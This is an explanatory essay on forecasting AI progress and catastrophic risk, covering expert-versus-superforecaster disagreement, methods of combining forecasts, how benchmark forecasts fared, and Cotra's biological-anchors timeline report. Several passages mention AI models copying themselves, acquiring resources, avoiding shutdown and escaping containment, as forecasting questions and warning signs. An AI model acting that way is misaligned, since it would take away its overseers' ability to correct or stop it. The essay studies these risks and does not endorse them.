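The researchers found little sign that the two groups misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Three of the eleven concerned participants also said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics. The evidence shows that the sceptics knew most of the concerned group's arguments, but they may have missed the most important one.

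To test near-term expectations, participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long-run risk. The best one was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The researchers measured the question's value using two typical participants who disagreed about the risk.

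| Chance of existential catastrophe | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic put the chance that testers would find the abilities at 15%, and the concerned participant put it at 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a forecast of 22%. The expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure that the researchers preferred, answering the question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

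That effect is small, but even an excellent question might not have a much larger one. People with consistent forecasts cannot expect to become less worried on average, because if they did, they should already be less worried. For the concerned participant, a 31.5% chance of rising to 30.5% exactly balances a 68.5% chance of falling to 19.4%. The expected gap shrinks only because the combined forecast gives the reassuring result a higher probability than that participant does. The median sceptic, who started at 0.1%, could not consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Large changes of mind are still possible. The median sceptic would have moved to 1% if testers found the abilities, but gave that discovery only a 1% chance.

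The cruxes also showed how little the groups trusted each other. For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would have become much less worried if three of five named AI safety researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered this question would not have changed their forecasts at all.

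Expectations for the distant future explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The organizers then asked about a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

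| Chance of any of these harms from AI | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than their total because each is a separate median. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups agree much more over a thousand years, but they widened the definition of harm as well as extending the period. The concerned group's forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms by the same date, its forecast was less than five times theirs. In relative terms, most of the increase in agreement therefore came from the wider definition. In percentage points, the gap grew from 20 to 27 with the wider definition and fell to 10 only with the longer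 period.

The remaining explanation is that the groups start from different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong in turn before humanity died out. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals became extinct soon after humans arrived on their continent. They thought people would survive alongside a more intelligent species only if a long series of things went well.

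This choice can greatly change the estimate. Suppose extinction requires five separate failures, each with an even chance. The probability of extinction is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival instead requires five separate successes, each with an even chance, the probability of survival is about 3% and that of extinction is about 97%. Both calculations treat the steps as independent, which is doubtful. For example, an AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be better at overcoming later obstacles.

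Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether to trust long chains of reasoning. One suggested that the concerned group relies on them because anyone predicting a break with precedent has to explain why it will happen, which takes a longer argument. A critic replied that this was probably true, but that complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that an argument is probably too weak if intelligent people with good forecasting records don't find it convincing. The critic also suspected the concerned group of bias, because its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

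The sceptics' unchanged views are weaker evidence than the critic supposed. The organizers had chosen people whose estimates were still below 1% after four months of discussion in the tournament, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within two years. Nobody has tested whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If its members trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold.

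Persistent disagreement does not prove that either group reasoned badly. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot keep disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that real people may start from different assumptions, and these two groups clearly did.

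### Two ways to combine the forecasts

A government that wants one number has to combine 0.12% and 20%. The plain average is 10.1%. The alternative is to average the odds, as Rosenberg and colleagues did with their pair's forecasts about METR. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which gives 0.0012 for the sceptics and 0.25 for the concerned group. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

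√(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.0173

Odds of 0.0173 correspond to a probability of 1.7%. In the earlier example, safeguards that cost 45 units are worth buying only if the chance of disaster is above 5%. The government would therefore buy them if its analysts used the plain average and refuse if they used the geometric mean, even though the forecasts were the same.

The plain average makes sense if one group's view of the world is right and the government can't tell which. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of disaster is half of 0.12% plus half of 20%, or about 10%. Ord and colleagues used the same method to allow for flawed safety arguments. But the result depends almost entirely on the highest forecast. If the sceptics lowered their forecast a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the plain average would hardly change, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%.

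With the geometric mean, it also makes no difference whether an analyst combines the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both groups learn of something that is ten times as likely if disaster is coming as if it is not. Each should multiply its odds by ten, which raises the sceptics' forecast to 1.2% and the concerned group's to 71%. The geometric mean of these new forecasts is 14.8%, the same figure an analyst gets by updating the old mean of 1.7%. The plain average of the new forecasts is 36%, but updating the old average gives 53%. A defender of the plain average can reply that the concerned group gave the evidence a higher probability beforehand and so now deserves more weight. With that correction, the average of the new forecasts is also 53%.

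More seriously, one very low forecast can overwhelm the rest in a geometric mean. One sceptic began the project at 0.0000001%, and combining that with a forecast of 20% gives 0.0016%. People are also bad at expressing the tiny probabilities that affect the geometric mean most. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction rather than a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible to this, but offered no test of it.

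The plain average seems the better choice, because the groups had heard much the same arguments and differed mainly over which picture of the future to believe. But equal weights are hard to justify when the groups are the same size only because the organizers recruited eleven people for each side. The result passes 5% once the government gives the concerned group a weight of about 25% under the plain average, or about 71% under the geometric mean. Neither rule can remove correlated errors, and people recruited through the same network probably share some.

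The government could also decline to combine the forecasts and, as Lohn proposes, ask separately about the evidence for and against a catastrophe. A single figure of 10.1% or 1.7% would hide that hardly anyone in the project held that view. The choice of rule matters only if the break-even probability lies between the two forecasts. If a disaster without safeguards would be bad enough to lower the break-even probability to 0.05%, even the sceptics' forecast of 0.12% would justify the safeguards. One sceptic called both a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die "too damn high" and saw no reason for policy to differ between them.

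### A million deaths or $100 billion

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported a more alarming headline result from a much larger survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. After three rounds, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no further measures. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons development. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%.

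These figures depend heavily on what counts as catastrophic. The experts could count more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person alive. Treating it as equal to a million deaths values a life at $100,000, roughly a hundredth of the figure US regulators use. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Experts rating the risk of inequality and unemployment, for example, were probably thinking of lost income rather than a million deaths.

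The table lists this result with the earlier forecasts. Where it gives two figures, the lower is from superforecasters or sceptics and the higher is from experts or the concerned group.

| What counts as the disaster | Deadline | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| A million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |
| About 800 million deaths | 2100 | 2.13% and 12% |
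| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 1% and 32% |
| Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
| Extinction, loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being | 2100 | 7.6% and 35% |

The Delphi study has the earliest deadline in the table, yet its estimate is higher than every figure except the concerned group's for 60% of humanity and for the wider set of harms. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier tournaments, with thresholds such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. The panels differed too, so the definition of catastrophe may not explain the whole gap. The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the other figures are medians.

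The headline also doesn't give the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be 85%. If the same events caused all of them, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest-rated risk. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

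Saeri and colleagues can fairly reply that they set out to rank the risks, and that a shared definition is good enough for comparing them. But the five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so even their order is uncertain. The researchers also go further than ranking when they argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, though they describe 10% as a reference level, not an objective threshold. Their argument is persuasive if the catastrophe is a million deaths, because the expected number of deaths would be 100,000. If it is a loss of $100 billion, the expected loss is $10 billion, which would justify spending up to that amount on prevention but would be a weak reason to halt the technology.

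## Forecasts of AI progress are scored against events

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction, but many of the people who made such forecasts also predicted outcomes that are now known, such as how well AI would do in mathematics competitions. On most questions about AI, both experts and superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Averaging many forecasts cannot correct an error like this, which most of them share.

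### The tournament's first 38 answers

Thirty-eight of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament now have known answers, and four of those were about tests of AI ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
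| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but it is hard to say how much more a government should trust them. The four results were not independent, because a general improvement in language models raises all these scores at once. If they had been independent, they would favor the experts by a factor of about 65, since multiplying the four figures gives 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. Any one result alone favors the experts by a factor of only two to four. An analyst who began by trusting both groups equally and counted only one result would give the experts a weight of between 68% and 79% on the pace of AI.

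Unlike with AI, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only about AI, where progress was fast.

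Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individuals were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast did not beat the trend formula either, although it was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which is roughly the gap between an average participant and one who does better than 84% of the others.

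*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI benchmark scores with the actual scores. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were furthest off. Some scores were at the far upper end of the ranges the forecasters had considered possible.

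### Larger misses in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. An early question concerned FrontierMath, a test whose problems might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated that forecast in February 2026, and AI passed that score within months.

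In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The table combines some of his results with a LEAP forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

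| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
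| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The forecast about mathematics came from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) recounts how OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, is one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. The median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

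Mathematicians were also surprised when OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more open problems in October. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one result "was complete science fiction".

Such announcements do not show how often AI fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems chosen in advance, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other systems solved none. Astra's success rate was only 3%, but each solution cost only about $10,000, and a company that can afford thousands of attempts will still solve many problems.

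### Forecasts that came close or were too fast

People who followed AI closely predicted its progress well over a single year. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the math benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of machine-learning research, slightly too high on one coding test and somewhat too low on everyday computer use. The only benchmark forecast that missed by a lot was in cybersecurity, where they expected 62% and the best system scored 82%.

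Most of these forecasters had joined through a newsletter and social media, so they were not a typical group of experts. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this later predicted the benchmarks about as well, so a belief in rapid progress does not explain the good results. The short horizon probably helped, since errors about a growth rate have less time to compound. Even this group forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

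Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A government that based its employment policy on their forecasts would have been well served so far.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a scenario called AI 2027 that describes very rapid progress from 2025 through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions by prominent people, four of which failed. One was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so it is a poor guide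 to forecasters in general. Todd judges company leaders more kindly and finds that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

### How a crowd can be wrong together

Averaging improves a forecast when people's mistakes differ, because one person's high guess offsets another's low one. Correlated errors don't offset each other. Suppose n people forecast the same number. Let σ² be the variance of each person's error, which is the average squared error if nobody is biased in advance, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. To find the variance of the crowd's average, add n individual variances of σ² to n(n − 1) paired terms of ρσ², then divide by n². This simplifies to:

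σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term but not the first. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, the bracket equals 0.3 + 0.007, or 0.307. One divided by 0.307 is 3.3, so the 100 forecasters are equivalent to about three independent ones.

| Number of forecasters | Worth in independent people if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
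| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If each person's typical error in forecasting a benchmark score is 20 percentage points, the average of 100 forecasts has a typical error of 2 points when their errors are independent, and 11 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. A government that treated 100 advisers with such correlated errors as independent would be far too confident in their average.

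The 0.3 is only an illustration, but LEAP's forecasts show signs of shared judgment. *Introducing LEAP* compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance would produce about 5%. Adding another profession to the panel therefore brought in less new judgment than one might hope. The typical expert's forecast on FrontierMath was much too low, so the similarity there can't be explained by every group being right.

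Open disagreement doesn't guarantee independence either. A quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Forecasts can vary this widely and still be centered on the wrong value.

### Shared reasons for expecting slower progress

Todd traces his own misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, and he often chose a number halfway between, but the faster trend continued. Small differences in a growth rate also soon matter a great deal. For example, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months. Starting from 1.5 hours, the horizon would reach 6.8 hours after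 a year at the old rate and 12 hours with a four-month doubling time.

His other mistake was to misread progress on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal multiples. A rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so a step of the same size from 10% leads to 20%, not 12%. If a score doubles at regular intervals from 2%, the first two doublings add 6 points and the fourth and fifth add 48. A forecaster who extends the early gains in a straight line will therefore guess far too low. The score can't keep doubling as it approaches 100%, so forecasters who assume it will can guess too high.

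Forecasters in the 2022 tournament may also have underestimated investment. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of spending on the largest training runs with an estimate by Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending to grow 6.4% to 11% a year and experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. Over eight years, growth of 10% a year roughly doubles spending, and growth of 60% multiplies it by 43. On a related question about computing in 2030, the experts' forecasts started well above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, which made the two groups' errors more similar.

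LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives its experts' median chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem as 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Extending that rate, without considering AI, gives a chance of another solution of about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the panel's medians. This suggests that the experts gave little weight to AI, though it does not prove that they extrapolated from the historical rate.

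The panel's forecasts are partly defensible. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which many forecasters thought made the early dates almost impossible, so their low figures partly reflected the rules rather than doubts about AI. The trend was also uncertain in early 2025, and it is often sensible to expect an unusual burst of progress to fade. Misreading a logarithmic scale is harder to excuse, because the necessary data were already available.

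Experts have been revising their forecasts, mostly toward faster progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. LEAP's experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026. Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction are probably reacting too slowly to the evidence, though a single revision is not enough to show this.

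### The AI Futures Project moves its forecast to 2027

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts by an unusually large amount in November 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported forecasts only slightly earlier than before. Then METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

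In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

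They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress to AI, although even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several other methods, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic's data are misleading, most of the methods will be wrong together. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusion.

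LEAP's experts were far from that view in spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it came at all. The definition required AI to outperform very good professionals at nearly all economically useful desk work, at no more than five times the cost. This definition differs from the AI Futures Project's milestones, but not enough to explain a gap of more than 20 years between the forecasts.

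### What faster progress implies about danger

The chance of an AI catastrophe by a given date is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5% chance of powerful AI by 2040 and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives, for a total of 0.5%. If recent progress raises the first figure to 50%, the total rises to 5%, the level at which the safeguards in the first section's example become worth buying. For a forecaster who makes the same revision but sees only a 0.1% chance that powerful AI causes a catastrophe, the total rises from 0.005% to 0.05%, which is still too low to justify buying them.

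The events of 2025 and 2026 mainly affect the first figure. They matter less for forecasts with distant deadlines, since the sceptics in the 2023 project already gave AI a 90% chance of outperforming people in most fields by 2100. But if such AI arrives earlier, people will have less time to develop safeguards, which could raise the second figure too.

In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. But the accuracy score covered climate, weapons and other subjects as well as AI, so these correlations are a weak test of whether the people who anticipated AI's progress were also more worried about it.

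Some observers think the results should alarm people anyway. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptical computer scientists once named two signs that would be grounds for panic: AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium problems. He argues that both have now occurred and objects to people who respond by naming a new sign. Anyone who chose those tests in advance and has kept the same estimate of the risk should explain why. But a proof is evidence of ability at a task with a checkable answer, and little evidence of whether an AI would act against its makers' wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether such reasoning skills will carry over beyond mathematics and programming.

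Epoch's review also reports that the 421 forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many forecasters had correctly doubted that AI would invent new kinds of weapon. But a model also qualified as high-risk if it gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one, and the forecasters had underestimated that help.

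The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If the AI Futures Project is right, governments will have to decide whose judgment to trust about three years before the question resolves.

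## An influential forecast and the community that relied on it

In the early 2020s, the best-known forecast of when "transformative AI" would arrive was a draft report that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released in 2020. The term means software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared the computation needed to train such software with quantities from biology, such as the activity of a human brain, and got a median date of about 2050. One of her main inputs has since proved badly wrong. She had warned readers that she had hardly studied it, but few seem to have checked it.

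### From brains to a date

The blogger Scott Alexander explained the method in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra began with a colleague's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumed that a comparable AI would need ten times as many. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, and the difference depends partly on the "horizon", the time that passes before the AI learns whether it acted well. For a person, the horizon is about a second when playing a slot machine and may be ten years when founding a company.

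Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, or whether this was the best approach, so she gave weights to six estimates. The lifetime estimate multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second by the 10⁹ seconds of a childhood and adolescence. The evolutionary estimate adds up the computation done by every animal brain that has ever existed, treating each animal as a nematode worm.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed for training | Weight |
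|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| One human upbringing | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Size of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low.

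She then forecast when somebody could afford the training. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. Putting all this together, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She also tried more extreme assumptions, which produced medians of 2040 and 2090, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

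### Objections at the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to warn about AI, attacked the report in a long essay in December 2021. He thought the comparison with biology carried no information. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, and he saw no better reason to expect AI to use computation as a brain does. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted the growth of computing power almost exactly but wrongly expected human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that Cotra's date was about 30 years away, since AI forecasters had been saying "30 years" for decades. He expected AI sooner because he thought researchers would probably find a better approach than the one she had extrapolated.

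Cotra's defenders could reply that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Paul Christiano, who had helped her with the report, also offered evidence from chess. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, while modern hardware would have cut the budget by far more than a thousandfold. That made algorithms look much less important than hardware. But Christiano noted that algorithms look more important if the goal is to play at the 2015 level, because the old programs could not reach it on any realistic amount of hardware.

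Two other critics came closer to the real problem. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model depended mostly on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. He added, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on very little research. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. He also objected that she had used single values for uncertain rates, which made the results look more certain than they were.

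### Which number was wrong

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison of Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. The two forecasters had expected "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation, but they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. With Epoch's numbers, the date forecast by Davidson's version moves from 2043 to 2030.

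A simplified calculation shows how much each error matters. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Two of Cotra's estimates for transformative AI were 10³³ operations, ten billion times more. The table gives the time needed to close that gap at a steady rate. Cotra's own date was later partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

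| Inputs corrected | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 18 |
| Amount of computation | 4.7-fold | 15 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 8.3-fold | 11 |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 10 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress removes most of the error only if Cotra's limit on how far algorithms could improve is also raised. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* who quotes her assumptions gives that limit as about a thousandfold by 2100 for a network with a horizon of hours. If efficiency triples every year, it rises 729-fold in six years, which nearly reaches the limit. With the limit in place, correcting the rate would shorten the wait only from 18 years to 16.

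Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress would be harder on a broader task. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the shortfall. The study accounts for the rest, because halving every 16 months is a gain of only 68% a year. Later research found that algorithms improve far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the one in the study, where researchers have already made the simplest gains. She wrote that of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

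Cotra's estimate of how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain may be a second weak input. *Open Thread 422*, also by Alexander, relays comments from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who gives her figure as roughly 300-fold (Alexander's review had given tenfold) and notes that it drew on comparisons such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Those comparisons would have produced much the same figure 20 years earlier or later, so they reveal little about the algorithms of 2020.

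The inputs clearly contained an error, but nobody can yet be sure that the date was wrong. Cotra's definition of transformative AI implied world economic growth of 20% to 30% a year. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), wrote that a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for a change that large. Alexander judged the report by the arrival of human-level AI, which could come years before such growth.

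In 2022, Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she had decided that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world. Alexander reports that she now thinks Nostalgebraist was right in spirit. In February 2026, after joining METR, Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the software forecasts she had made a month earlier already seemed much too conservative. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year.

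She is a capable forecaster who came third among more than 400 people forecasting AI progress in 2025, according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. Yudkowsky was right that her inputs pointed to too late a date, but in Alexander's view, the new approach Yudkowsky expected has not replaced deep learning. Instead, deep learning improved faster than she had assumed.

### What the funder did with the forecast

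Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder of AI safety, had commissioned the report to inform its own grants. In December 2025 Yudkowsky alleged that mistaken beliefs had controlled the foundation's funding. He meant Cotra's forecast date and another report for the foundation, by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that the two reports represented the foundation's view and would affect MIRI's chances of a grant. He asked insiders to correct him if he was wrong.

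One person who replied, a former employee of a research center that the foundation funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin were a fair summary of the foundation's beliefs in 2020, but doubted that they had much effect on technical grants. He argued that people who fund such research prefer to prepare for an early arrival because their work can make the most difference in that case. The person who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 wrote that a 10% to 50% chance of such AI by 2036 had been "plenty to motivate urgent action". He or she added that the staff had planned for the possibility that only ten, five or three years remained.

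People have reason to describe their own past decisions favorably, but the public record partly supports these accounts. In 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that it was giving AI high priority partly because it saw more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. A funder that acts on the chance of early arrival can choose sensible grants even if its median estimate is 15 years too late.

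Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He compared such statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, just as others are heading for the lifeboats. The comparison works only if the passengers already know that the ship is sinking, which was the point in dispute. It works better as a criticism of the foundation's public statements than of how it chose its grants.

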